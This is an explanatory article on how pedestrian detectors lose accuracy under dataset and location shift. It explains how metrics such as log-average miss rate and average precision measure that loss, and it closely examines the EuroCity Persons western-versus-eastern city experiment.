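# How person detectors lose accuracy when traffic scenes change, and how benchmarks measure the loss

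## Person detectors and the scenes they are trained on

A person detector is a program that finds the people in an image and marks where each one is. Car safety systems, surveillance systems and robots use such programs. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of example images. For traffic, those images come from particular streets, times of day and seasons. The same detector often misses more people or raises more false alarms in another city, after dark or in heavy rain.

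How much this matters depends on whether a human is driving. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) considered a detection performance of about 90% acceptable for driver assistance if false alarms are close to zero. They argued that a fully self-driving car needs a much better detector because no driver is there to catch its mistakes.

### From an image to a list of boxes

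A person detector usually takes a single colour image, such as a 1920 by 1024 pixel frame from a camera behind the windscreen. It outputs a list of bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark persons. Each box has a confidence score, which is higher when the network's evidence for a person at that spot is stronger. The raw list also contains many weak candidates, such as a lamp post with a very low score, so whoever deploys the detector sets an operating threshold, the confidence score above which the system acts on a detection. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more persons but also raises more false alarms. Benchmarks avoid depending on one threshold by scoring a detector over a range of them, most often with the log-average miss rate (LAMR), where lower is better.

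Detectors come in three main families. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and correct its outline. The standard example is Faster R-CNN, which performs both stages in one network. The first part of the network lays anchors, which are preset boxes of several sizes and proportions, over the image and keeps the promising ones. The second part then classifies what each of them contains. Cascade R-CNN, used in many of the experiments on changed scenes, runs several such second parts in sequence so that each can remove more false candidates.

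One-stage detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO series, skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes across the whole image in a single pass. This makes them faster. In 2018, Braun and colleagues ran YOLOv3 at 3.8 images per second and Faster R-CNN at 1.7 on the same computer. Many later one-stage designs do not use anchors, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The company that develops YOLO26 reports that the model takes between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4 graphics chip. Its main accuracy figure was measured on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, so it does not show how accurate the model is on unfamiliar streets.

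Both families tend to produce several boxes for one person. Most of their designs remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. In a crowd, a deleted box may belong to a second person standing close behind the first.

Transformer detectors, which began with DETR, avoid that step. The network has a fixed set of "object queries", each of which can predict one box. During training, an algorithm pairs every annotated object with exactly one query, so the network learns to predict one box per object. RT-DETR was the first detector of this kind to run in real time, according to *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026). Some recent YOLO models, including YOLO26, also use one-to-one pairing.

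A detector's design can itself be tailored to one dataset, and the same settings may not suit another. In the anchor-based detectors that Braun and colleagues tested, a person whose shape matches no anchor cannot be used as a training example or detected, so developers choose anchors to suit their data. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, adapted Faster R-CNN to the Caltech benchmark, a set of street images from Los Angeles. They fitted the anchor sizes to the heights of Caltech's pedestrians, enlarged the images and made three further changes, and the LAMR fell from 20.98 to 10.27.

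### Training, validation and test sets

Annotators draw a box around each person in the training images. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's boxes with the annotated ones and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference. For most detectors in this field, developers start with a network already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images, and continue its training on street scenes.

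A second group of annotated images, the validation set, lets developers compare versions of the detector and decide when to stop training. The test set is a third group, which they should not use until the detector is final. Benchmark organisers often keep the test annotations secret and limit the number of submissions, because developers who could submit repeatedly would gradually fit their detectors to the test set.

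These precautions expose a detector that has memorised its training images, but do much less to expose one that works only on the streets in the recordings. For example, Braun and colleagues cut the recordings for EuroCity Persons, a dataset built from drives through European cities, into chunks of at least 20 minutes. They divided every chunk into 60% training, 10% validation and 30% test images so that a rain shower or a certain type of building would appear in all three parts. They cut only when the car was moving faster than 7 km/h, to keep the same pedestrian from appearing on both sides of a cut.

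Testing detectors on held-out images from the city they were trained on is a fair way to rank them against each other, but a low error there is weak evidence that a detector will work in other cities. The test images come from the same camera as the training images, often on the same day, and their boxes are drawn under the same rules. CityPersons, the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, uses 18 cities for training, 3 for validation and 6 others for testing. Its test streets are new to the detector, although nearly all the cities are German and the labelling rules stay the same.

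### Dataset bias

The underlying problem is dataset bias, the difference between a collection of images and the world it is supposed to represent. The problem had this name before neural networks took over the field. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, demonstrated it with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of twelve well-known image collections to recognise which collection a picture came from. This should be very hard if every collection is a fair sample of the same visual world, but the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of that success is unsurprising, since some collections favour whole scenes and others single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the game using only cut-out cars from five collections, and the classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared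 with 20% for guessing.

They then measured how much the bias lowers a detector's accuracy. They trained one person detector on each of six collections and tested every detector on all six. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of persons found with the share of detections that are correct; higher is better. The mean was 71.1 when a detector was tested on the collection it was trained on and 45.6 on the others. The individual figures are rough because each test run contained only 10 persons, although each run was repeated 20 times.

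The results for individual detectors are more informative than those means. The detector trained on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs unrelated to the Caltech street images, dropped from 100 on its own collection to 22.7 on the others. The one trained on PASCAL scored 56.3 on its own collection and 59.8 on the others, because some of the others were easier. On MSRC images, for example, it scored 74.8, about the same as the 74.7 of the detector trained on MSRC. Comparing a detector's score on its own collection with its score on others therefore mixes the effect of unfamiliar images with the difficulty of those images. Separating the two requires a second detector trained on the new images.

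Networks can still identify which dataset an image came from, even when the datasets are larger. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with three huge sets of web images. A modern network named the right source for 84.7% of images it had not seen before, compared with 33.3% by chance. When they randomly split a single dataset into pretend datasets, the network found no pattern that carried over to new images, as expected.

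In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) traced much of a network's accuracy at telling image collections apart to image resolution. The collections differ in their original picture sizes, and resizing leaves faint traces that a network can use. When the researchers grouped the same kinds of images by content instead, the collections became almost impossible to separate. They studied web photographs, not driving scenes, but the same caution seems to apply to street datasets, which also differ in resolution. Even if a program can tell two street datasets apart, only testing a person detector can show whether the detector will fail on either one.

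### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a detector is trained on and the images it is tested or used on. It can take at least three forms, which need different remedies.

The same crossing looks different at noon and at eleven at night. Even if the people are the same, the night image has less contrast, weaker colours and more motion blur. A change of camera can have a similar effect. Braun and colleagues noted that images from KITTI, an older driving dataset, and from EuroCity Persons differ in colour and style even to the human eye.

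The mix of people who are easy and hard to detect may also change while the picture quality stays the same. A shopping street has a few walkers in plain view on a quiet morning, but on a Saturday afternoon most people are partly hidden behind someone else. Datasets also differ in this mix. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 60% of the pedestrians in Caltech are fully visible, compared with fewer than 30% in CityPersons.

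A detector's overall miss rate can rise just because more of the people in a scene are partly hidden. Suppose a detector misses 5% of fully visible people and 40% of partly hidden ones. On a street where 60% of people are fully visible and the rest are partly hidden, it misses 19% overall. On a street where only 30% are fully visible, it misses 29.5%. The overall miss rate is more than half again as high, although the detector performs as well as before on each group.

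Finally, the labelling rules may differ between datasets. If a man crosses the road with one arm stretched out, his box in EuroCity Persons reaches to the outermost parts of his body, including his hand. In CityPersons, the annotator draws a line from the top of his head to the midpoint between his feet, and software adds a box that is always 0.41 times as wide as it is high. A detector trained on one kind of box can score lower on the other even though it has found the man, without any change in the street or in anyone's safety.

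These kinds correspond roughly to what Torralba and Efros called capture bias, selection bias and label bias. They added a fourth, which concerns everything in the images other than the object. When they tested detectors against background drawn from all six collections, performance fell by about 20% for three of them. On a street, the equivalent might be a row of shop windows full of mannequins and posters, which can cause more false alarms even when the pedestrians are the same.

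In practice, different kinds of scene change occur together. Season, weather and time of day affect the light, what people wear and how many of them are out. The average number of pedestrians per image in EuroCity Persons ranged from 1.8 in Leipzig, where it rained during the recording, to 9.5 in Lyon. If a detector did worse in one of these cities, the cause might be the weather, the crowding or the place. An experiment has to hold two of these constant to measure the effect of the third.

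### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few image datasets. Braun and colleagues compared the recording conditions of the older driving datasets with those of their own. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) used CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian in *Pedestrian Detection* to cover people outside the usual driving scenes, with more varied poses, lighting and occlusion. BDD100K is a large American driving dataset. ACDC and DAWN were collected specifically to cover bad conditions.

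| Dataset | Source of images | Places | Day or night, and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Car camera | Los Angeles | Day; dry |
| KITTI | Car camera | One city | Day; dry |
| CityPersons | Car camera | 27 cities, nearly all German | Day; mostly dry |
| EuroCity Persons | Car camera | 31 cities in 12 European countries | Day and night; dry and wet |
| BDD100K | Car camera | United States | Day and night; mixed weather |
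| ACDC | Car camera | Switzerland | Day and night; fog, rain, snow |
| DAWN | Traffic images from the web | Various | Fog, rain, snow, sandstorms |
| CrowdHuman | Web images | Various | Varied |
| Wider Pedestrian | Driving and surveillance scenes | Various | Varied |

Some entries need qualification. Zhang and colleagues wrote that CityPersons covers "various weather conditions", but Braun and colleagues listed it as dry. "Wet" in EuroCity Persons excludes heavy rain and snowfall, so the dataset cannot be used to test detectors in those conditions.

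The number of images in a dataset is a poor guide to its variety. Caltech has almost 250,000 frames but only about 2,300 different people, because the same pedestrians appear in many frames; researchers usually keep only every thirtieth. CityPersons has only 5,000 images, but its training set alone contains roughly 20,000 different people. An experiment by Omran, Hosang and colleagues (2014) suggests that variety can matter more than a similar viewpoint. In *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?*, they trained one detector on KITTI and another on INRIA, a small set of photographs from cities, beaches and mountains, and tested both on Caltech. The detector trained on INRIA made fewer errors, even though KITTI and Caltech both come from car cameras and look alike.

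*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reported that the best detectors trained on Caltech had come close to human performance on Caltech's own test images. It also found that several designs made specifically for pedestrians had more than twice the error on Caltech when they were trained on CityPersons instead of Caltech.

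## How detection errors are counted

Benchmark software scores a detector by comparing its boxes with the annotators' boxes, image by image. The score depends on conventions about what counts as a match, which people to include and how to average the results. Changing some of these conventions can shift a published error rate by several points, even if the detector stays the same.

### Matching boxes to persons

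The software measures how well two boxes match by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the shift is 14 pixels, the IoU is 0.48.

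A detection is a hit if its IoU with an annotated person exceeds 0.5. Braun and colleagues kept this common and fairly loose threshold because a walking person's outline keeps changing. If several boxes pass the threshold for the same person, only the one with the highest confidence score is a hit. The others are false positives, as are boxes that match no one. An annotated person with no matching box is a miss.

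A badly placed box therefore counts as two errors. With the 14-pixel shift, the software records a missed person and a false detection, even though the detector responded to a real person. Such errors are common. Braun and colleagues sorted the false positives of their Faster R-CNN detector by cause and found that duplicates and boxes that touched a person or an ignore region (an area left out of the scoring) made up about 40% of them at a very strict threshold and about 60% at a very loose one.

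### From counts to a curve

The counts depend on the confidence threshold, *c*. The software discards every detection that scores below *c*, then counts the hits (TP), the misses (FN) and the false positives (FP) that remain. Two rates follow from these counts:

miss rate(*c*) = FN(*c*) / (TP(*c*) + FN(*c*))

FPPI(*c*) = FP(*c*) / number of images

FPPI stands for false positives per image. In a test set of 200 images with 1,000 annotated people, a detector with a threshold of 0.9 might find 700 people and make 10 false detections, giving a miss rate of 30% and an FPPI of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, it might find 850 people and make 100 false detections, giving a miss rate of 15% and an FPPI of 0.5. Repeating the count at every threshold produces a curve of miss rate against FPPI. Researchers usually draw it with logarithmic scales on both axes, so equal distances represent equal ratios.

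The log-average miss rate (LAMR) covers the part of this curve between 0.01 and 1 FPPI. The camera that Braun and colleagues used records 20 images per second, so 0.01 FPPI means one false detection every five seconds and 1 FPPI means 20 every second. A car that tracks objects from image to image can discard many of these, but even 0.01 FPPI is far above the near-zero false alarm rate that driver assistance needs.

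### The log-average miss rate

To calculate LAMR, the software reads the miss rate at nine FPPI values that are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale. If the curve has no point at one of these values, the software takes the point with the highest FPPI below it. The score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates, *m*₁ to *m*₉:

LAMR = exp[(ln *m*₁ + ln *m*₂ + … + ln *m*₉) / 9] = (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*₉)^(1/9)

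Here is an invented detector:

| FPPI | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40% | 32% | 26% | 21% | 17% | 14% | 11% | 9% | 7% |

Its LAMR is about 17%, while the plain mean of the nine values is 19.7%.

Because LAMR is a geometric mean, it depends on relative changes in the miss rate. Halving the miss rate at any one of the nine points lowers this detector's LAMR from 16.9% to 15.7%, whether the rate falls from 40% to 20% or from 7% to 3.5%. With a plain mean, the first change would lower the score by 2.2 points and the second by 0.4. The same drop in percentage points lowers LAMR more where the miss rate is already low. Going from 7% to 6% at the loose end of the curve improves LAMR about six times as much as going from 40% to 39% at the strict end.

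Very different curves can therefore have the same LAMR. A second detector that missed 17% of people at all nine points would have the same score as the first. It would miss far fewer people than the first at 0.01 FPPI (17% against 40%) but far more at 1 FPPI (17% against 7%). A developer who could tolerate few false alarms would want the second detector but could not tell this from LAMR alone. A LAMR of 17% also does not mean that a deployed system misses 17% of pedestrians, because its miss rate depends on the one threshold it uses.

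LAMR is still the standard score in this field. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for securing machine-learning systems, describes it as the most popular measure for pedestrian detection. However, not all papers use the same formula for it. *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection* (2018) defines "log-average miss rate" as the plain mean of the miss rates at 0.1, 1 and 10 FPPI, so its scores are not comparable with those on pedestrian benchmarks.

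### Average precision and mAP

General object detection uses average precision (AP), and so do many studies of bad weather. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of persons found, or 1 minus the miss rate. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Braun and colleagues calculated AP from eleven recall levels, *r* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1:

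AP = (1/11) × [P(0) + P(0.1) + … + P(1)]

P(*r*) is the highest precision the detector reaches at any threshold where its recall is at least *r*. When a detector loses accuracy, its AP falls and its LAMR rises. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for several object classes, such as persons, cars and bicycles.

Because mAP averages AP over all classes, it is a poor measure of how well a detector finds pedestrians. In a test with five classes, a 20-point fall in AP for persons lowers mAP by only 4 points if AP for the other classes doesn't change. And a large fall in mAP may be mostly due to a fall in AP for cars.

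Precision also depends on how many people are in the street. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people and produces one false positive in every ten images. With one person per image, ten images yield 9 hits and 1 false positive, so precision is 90%. With ten people per image, they yield 90 hits and 1 false positive, so precision is about 99%. The miss rate and FPPI are the same in both cases. AP for persons can therefore fall just because rain empties the pavements.

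### Which persons count

Headline scores leave out many of the people in the images. Benchmarks report them for a "reasonable" subset, the persons who are tall enough in the image and visible enough, and treat everyone else as an ignore region. They also define subsets for harder cases. The limits differ between EuroCity Persons and CityPersons, for which the table gives the values that Hasan and colleagues used:

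| Subset | EuroCity Persons | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Over 40 px tall, under 40% occluded | At least 50 px tall, at least 65% visible |
| Small | 30 to 60 px tall, under 40% occluded | 50 to 75 px tall, at least 65% visible |
| Heavily hidden ("occluded" or "heavy") | Over 40 px tall, 40 to 80% occluded | At least 50 px tall, 20 to 65% visible |

The "small" subsets of EuroCity and CityPersons barely overlap. The two datasets also measure visibility somewhat differently. EuroCity's annotators assigned each person to an occlusion band, such as 10 to 40%. For CityPersons, Zhang and colleagues divided the area of a box around the visible parts by the area of the full-body box.

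These limits have a large effect on the score. Braun and colleagues trained and tested their Faster R-CNN on CityPersons and obtained a LAMR of 17.2 with their own settings and 12.2 with Zhang and colleagues' settings for the reasonable subset. The first figure is much worse than the 12.8 that Zhang and colleagues had published for the same task, and the second is slightly better. The five-point difference is larger than the gain from the pre-training on EuroCity Persons that Braun and colleagues were testing, which lowered LAMR by 2.3 points under their own settings and by 1.3 under Zhang's.

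The choice of subset matters even more. TU Delft, the Dutch university that hosts the EuroCity benchmark, lists four scores for every submitted detector. The detector with the lowest LAMR on the reasonable subset, submitted in March 2020, scored 4.2% there, 9.5% on small persons and 21.6% on occluded ones.

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, objected that the reasonable subset gives most weight to people far from the car and can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car. Their 2022 experiments used the CityPersons validation images. They calculated that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to brake for a pedestrian. A pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in these images. Only 348 of the clearly visible persons were at least that tall, while 1,269 were smaller. By proportion,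 a person at the 50-pixel limit is more than 80 metres away.

Feifel and colleagues then trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four network designs, and compared the designs' average scores. The design with the worst LAMR on the reasonable subset, 11.6, was second best for nearby pedestrians, with 4.5. The researchers also counted only "ghost detections", false positives unrelated to any person. On that count, the design that was second best on the reasonable subset was the worst of the four for nearby pedestrians. The differences for nearby pedestrians were small compared with the variation between training runs, so the new ranking is uncertain. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat the headline LAMR as a measure of danger to people just ahead of the car.

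### Target difficulty and transfer loss

Torralba and Efros showed experimentally that when a detector is tested in new conditions, the change in its score also reflects how hard the new images are. To separate this difficulty from the effect of changing conditions, researchers need a target-trained reference, which is a detector of the same design trained on data from the new conditions.

Call the original dataset the source, A, and the new one the target, B. Let E(A→B) be the LAMR of a detector trained on A and tested on B. Then:

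E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(B→B) − E(A→A)] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)]

The left side is the change in score. The first bracket, the target difficulty, measures how much harder or easier the target is for a detector trained on it than the source is for a detector trained on the source. The second bracket, the transfer loss, is the moved detector's error minus the reference's error on the same test images. The equation always holds because the reference's error, E(B→B), cancels out.

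Hasan and colleagues published the scores needed for this calculation with Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector. The last three columns follow from their figures by subtraction:

| Cross-dataset test | Source score E(A→A) | Moved detector E(A→B) | Reference E(B→B) | Plain change | Target difficulty | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons→Caltech | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | −2.4 | −5.0 | +2.6 |
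| CityPersons→EuroCity Persons | 11.2 | 17.4 | 6.9 | +6.2 | −4.3 | +10.5 |
| EuroCity Persons→CityPersons | 6.9 | 10.9 | 11.2 | +4.0 | +4.3 | −0.3 |

The detector trained on CityPersons has a LAMR of 8.8 on Caltech, 42% higher than the 6.2 of a detector trained on Caltech. The plain change shows an improvement instead of this loss, because Caltech is much easier than CityPersons. On EuroCity Persons, the loss is 10.5 points, but the plain change shows only 6.2. In the opposite direction, a detector trained on EuroCity Persons does about as well on CityPersons as one trained there, although the plain change shows a loss of 4 points.

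The same reasoning appears in learning theory. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) includes an example in which one classifier is the best possible on both source and target, yet its error rises from zero on the source to 30% on the target because many of the target labels are random. To account for this, the paper compares excess risks, meaning each error minus the lowest error achievable on that data. For person detectors, nobody knows the lowest achievable error, so the error of the target-trained reference is a practical substitute.

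The split attributes the whole difference between the moved detector and the reference to where their training images came from, which assumes that both were trained on similar amounts of data. In Hasan and colleagues' experiments, the EuroCity Persons training images contained about 201,000 persons and the CityPersons training images about 19,000. The detector moved from EuroCity Persons to CityPersons had a transfer loss of −0.3, but its larger training set may have made up for a real loss caused by the move. Some of the 10.5-point loss in the other direction may come from training on about a tenth as many examples.

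Braun and colleagues found that LAMR falls with the logarithm of the training set's size. Their Faster R-CNN had a LAMR of 10.0 when trained on three quarters of the EuroCity images and 9.4 when trained on all of them. If the same slope held for smaller training sets, a tenfold cut would raise LAMR by around 5 points, or about half of the apparent transfer loss. This is only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate, because it comes from a different detector and extrapolates far from a small measured difference. It is cleaner to equalise the training sets' sizes before comparing, as Braun and colleagues did when they compared regions of Europe by training each region's detector on 15,000 pedestrians.

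The moved detector and the target-trained reference also have to be trained with the same method. *Align and Distill* (2024), a paper on adapting detectors to new conditions, makes this point and calls the reference an "oracle". Better image augmentation and averaging of the network's weights during training raised the AP of a detector trained without foggy images by 7.2 points on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with artificial fog. If only one of the two detectors had received these improvements, the measured transfer loss would have been wrong by several points.

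Even with equal data and training, the reference has an advantage unrelated to the scene because it has learned the target dataset's labelling rules, including how wide to draw a box. To address this, *VFM-UDA++* (2025), a study of networks that label every pixel of a street scene, proposes a "cross-domain oracle", a reference trained on many labelled real-world datasets but not on the target dataset. If every dataset followed the same rules, this oracle should do about as well as an ordinary reference, so a shortfall points to differences in labelling.

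A target-trained reference also needs many labelled images from the new conditions, which are often unavailable. Where feasible, *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, uses a comparison that needs fewer of these images. It trains the reference on a mixture of source and target data, then tests both this model and the source-trained one on the same target images, so that the difficulty of those images is still not mistaken for transfer loss.

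## EuroCity Persons and the effect of location

To isolate the effect of location, researchers need images from many places, taken with the same camera and labelled by the same rules. EuroCity Persons provides such images. Braun and colleagues, who worked at the car maker Daimler and at TU Delft, drove a vehicle with a camera behind the windscreen through 31 cities in 12 European countries. They used the recordings for a public benchmark and for an experiment that compared western with eastern cities.

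### The recordings

The team recorded 53 hours of video over all four seasons, or about 1.7 hours per city. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2019) explained in *EuroCity Persons*, the journal version of the 2018 paper, that they kept every 80th frame without any further selection. The video ran at 20 frames per second, so they kept one image every four seconds. If they had picked frames by hand, they might have favoured busy crossings and good light.

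Annotators labelled over 238,200 persons in over 47,300 images. About 92% are pedestrians, and the rest are riding bicycles, mopeds and similar vehicles. Many people appear only once, but someone waiting at a traffic light beside the stopped recording car can appear in several images. The 40,217 daytime images and the 7,118 night images form separate sets, each split into training, validation and test parts.

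EuroCity Persons covers Europe unevenly. Ten of the 31 cities are German, six are Italian and four are French, while seven countries contribute one city each. The cities lie between Toulouse in the west and Budapest in the east, and none is further north than Hamburg. Britain, Scandinavia and most of eastern Europe are missing.

The sample from each city is also small. On average, it has about 1,300 daytime images with 5,900 pedestrians, all from an hour or two of driving.

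### New people in known cities

The official test does not measure how well a detector works in a new city, because Braun and colleagues split each city's recording into training, validation and test images. A 20-minute chunk provides 12 minutes of training images, 2 minutes of validation images and 6 minutes of test images, so every test image in it lies within about eight minutes' drive of a training image.

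A detector trained on EuroCity Persons has therefore learned from images of Prague's building fronts, road signs and parked cars before it is tested on images of different people in the city.

Dividing every recording between the training and test sets makes sense for a benchmark whose main purpose is to rank detectors. If the team had reserved a few cities for testing, the scores would have depended heavily on which ones it chose. Lyon, for example, would have added crowds, while Leipzig would have added wet, nearly empty streets. But because every city appears in both sets, the scores probably overestimate how well a detector would do in a city outside the dataset's 31.

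### Baselines

Braun and colleagues tuned Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, SSD and R-FCN as baselines for later research. R-FCN is a two-stage detector like Faster R-CNN, but it does less separate computation for each proposed region. The scores are for pedestrians in the daytime images.

Faster R-CNN did best, but its score depended on which pedestrians were in its training data. Braun and colleagues trained one version only on people who were at most 40% hidden. It had the lowest LAMR on the reasonable subset, 7.3, but missed so many heavily hidden people that its LAMR on the occluded subset was 52.0. Another version, also trained on people who were up to 80% hidden, had a slightly worse reasonable LAMR of 8.1, but its occluded LAMR fell to 33.9. Braun and colleagues judged this second version the best overall.

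The journal article gives the same baseline scores as the 2018 preprint. The scores on the benchmark's own leaderboard are different, although the same team submitted them. EuroCity Persons' *Detection benchmark*, the archived leaderboard, has worse results for all four detectors:

| Detector | Journal article: reasonable | Journal article: occluded | Leaderboard: reasonable | Leaderboard: occluded |
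|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8.1 | 33.9 | 10.1 | 38.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 8.5 | 37.0 | 9.7 | 40.1 |
| SSD | 10.5 | 42.0 | 13.1 | 46.0 |
| R-FCN | 12.1 | 44.0 | 16.3 | 50.7 |

The leaderboard does not specify which version of Faster R-CNN the team submitted. The occluded score of 38.1 fits a version trained on heavily occluded people, since the versions trained without them all scored above 50. The ranking of the baselines also differs, with YOLOv3 ahead of Faster R-CNN on the leaderboard but behind it in the article. The EuroCity Persons benchmark page gives the same scoring formula as the article and does not explain the gap.

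Anyone measuring progress on this benchmark should therefore compare leaderboard entries only with leaderboard baselines. The best daytime entry has a LAMR of 4.2, which is 58% below that of the leaderboard's Faster R-CNN but only 42% below the 7.3 reported in the article.

A detector with a LAMR of 7 or 8 still makes many errors. With the threshold set to allow 0.3 false positives per image, Faster R-CNN mistook clothes, posters and reflections in shop windows for people. About three quarters of the false positives at this setting were less than 80 pixels tall. The detector also missed some people whose heads were hidden, which is rare in the training images, and some who were leaning on bicycles. It did better at close range, finding 97% of pedestrians 25 metres away. A person at that distance is about 100 pixels tall in these images, so by proportion the 40-pixel limit of the reasonable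 subset corresponds to a little over 60 metres.

### The final leaderboard

The benchmark opened with a trial phase, which the organisers announced on 31 March 2019 in EuroCity Persons' *News*. According to a notice on the EuroCity Persons website, the challenge no longer accepts submissions, but researchers can still request the images.

The final daytime table has 19 entries. SPNet, a detector that a team at Huawei submitted in March 2020, ranks first. LSFM came second with a score of 4.4 in October 2022, and also used TJU-DHD, a dataset from Tianjin University in China. The most recent entry, from January 2024, scored 12.1. Of the 15 entries from outside the organising team, nine beat all four baselines.

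Four of the 19 entries have YOLOv3 in their names, with LAMRs of 9.7, 27.3, 42.5 and 69.9. The best is the organisers' own. The other three may differ from it in input size, training time and settings, and the two worst come from a single submitter who improved from 69.9 to 42.5 in eight days. Two researchers' detectors from the same family can therefore score 60 points apart on the same images, so in cross-dataset tests a target-trained reference is useful only if the same people train it with the same care as the moved detector.

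The leaderboard contains no detector from 2025 or 2026, so it covers the field only up to early 2024. It is also unclear how new detectors could be added, since the organisers withheld the test annotations. Researchers can test on the validation images instead, but developers have had the annotations for those images since 2019 and may have tuned their detectors to them.

### Western against eastern cities

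Braun and colleagues tested the effect of location by forming two groups of cities from the dataset. The western group consisted of Basel, Dresden, Cologne, Nuremberg, Stuttgart, Ulm and Würzburg. The eastern group consisted of Bratislava, Budapest, Ljubljana, Prague and Zagreb. They chose groups that were similar in season, weather, time of day and number of people per image, so that these factors would not explain a difference between the groups.

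They divided each group's images into training, validation and test sets, with 15,000 pedestrians in each training set. They then trained one Faster R-CNN detector on the western images and another on the eastern images, and tested each detector on both groups. To check that the result did not depend on one particular division, they repeated the procedure 20 times. They rearranged the blocks of video among the three sets each time, and varied the block length between 10 and 30 minutes.

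The table shows the mean LAMR on the reasonable subset, with the standard deviation over the 20 repetitions in brackets:

| Training images | Tested on western cities | Tested on eastern cities |
|---|---|---|
| Western cities | 12.8 (1.3) | 11.2 (0.7) |
| Eastern cities | 14.5 (2.4) | 9.2 (0.5) |
| Both | 12.4 (1.4) | 9.8 (0.8) |

In both columns, the detector trained in the test region beats the one trained in the other region. The western detector still scores better in the east than in the west, while the eastern detector's LAMR is more than 50% higher in the west than in the east.

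Splitting each change into target difficulty and transfer loss explains the contrast:

| Cross-region test | Plain change | Target difficulty | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| West→East | −1.6 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| East→West | +5.3 | +3.6 | +1.7 |

The eastern images are easier by 3.6 points, which hides the western detector's loss and exaggerates the eastern detector's. The transfer losses are nearly equal in points but differ a little more as a share of the reference's error, at 22% on the eastern images and 13% on the western ones.

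A two-point rise in LAMR is a modest but real loss. Braun and colleagues projected that doubling their full training set of about 110,000 pedestrians would lower the LAMR of the same kind of detector from 9.4 to about 7.6. Moving to the other region therefore raised LAMR by about as much as doubling the data would lower it, although the location experiment used much smaller training sets. The loss was far smaller than the 14.8-point loss in the same paper for a daytime detector tested on night images.

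The detectors trained on both regions came close to the local ones. On eastern images, adding eastern training data recovered 1.4 of the 2.0 points that the western detector had lost. On western images, the mixed detector's mean was 0.4 lower than the local one's, but this difference is small compared with the variation between repetitions. A manufacturer selling cars in both regions would lose little accuracy by training a single detector on images from both.

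### The significance test

The averages alone do not rule out chance, particularly on the western images, where the eastern detector's standard deviation of 2.4 is larger than its mean loss of 1.7. Braun and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs. In each repetition, the local detector and the one trained on the other region run on the same test images, so subtracting one LAMR from the other cancels much of the variation due to easy or hard image sets.

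The test ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs. It then adds up the ranks of the differences that favour the local detector and does the same for those that favour the visitor. If the training region had no effect, both signs would be equally likely and the two sums would usually be similar. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of sums at least as lopsided as the observed ones. It was 0.0098 on the western images and 0.0020 on the eastern ones, so Braun and colleagues rejected the assumption at the 99% level for both regions.

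The two p-values equal 10/1,024 and 2/1,024 to four decimal places. The exact test produces these values for ten pairs, since ten differences have 1,024 possible combinations of signs, but Braun and colleagues described 20 pairs. The match may be a coincidence, because 20 pairs can also give p-values close to these. However, a mean difference of 2.0 with standard deviations of only 0.7 and 0.5 would normally give a much smaller p-value over 20 pairs.

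A more serious problem is that the pairs are not independent. All 20 repetitions reshuffle the same recordings from the same twelve cities, so an image in the test set in one repetition may be in the training set in the next. If roadworks in Budapest happened to cause the western detector to make errors, the same errors could recur in many repetitions, and the significance test would count them as new evidence each time. With 200 repetitions instead of 20, the researchers could have obtained a far smaller p-value without recording any new data.

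The p-values therefore indicate only whether the result would hold if these recordings were divided differently, which it very probably would. Whether it would hold for other western and eastern cities depends on how consistent the loss is from city to city, and the article gives results only by region. With so few cities, even a perfectly consistent loss would be weak evidence. If the visiting detector did worse in all five eastern cities, a Wilcoxon test with one pair per city would give a p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06. The same result in all seven western cities would give 2/128, or about 0.016.

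### Region or unfamiliar city

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the two-point loss comes from the change of region and how much from the change of city. The local detector was trained on images from the same region and the same cities as the test images, while the other detector was trained on images from a different region and different cities. Part of the loss may therefore have nothing to do with East and West. A detector trained in Stuttgart, Ulm and Cologne might also lose a point in Basel just because its training images included none from Basel.

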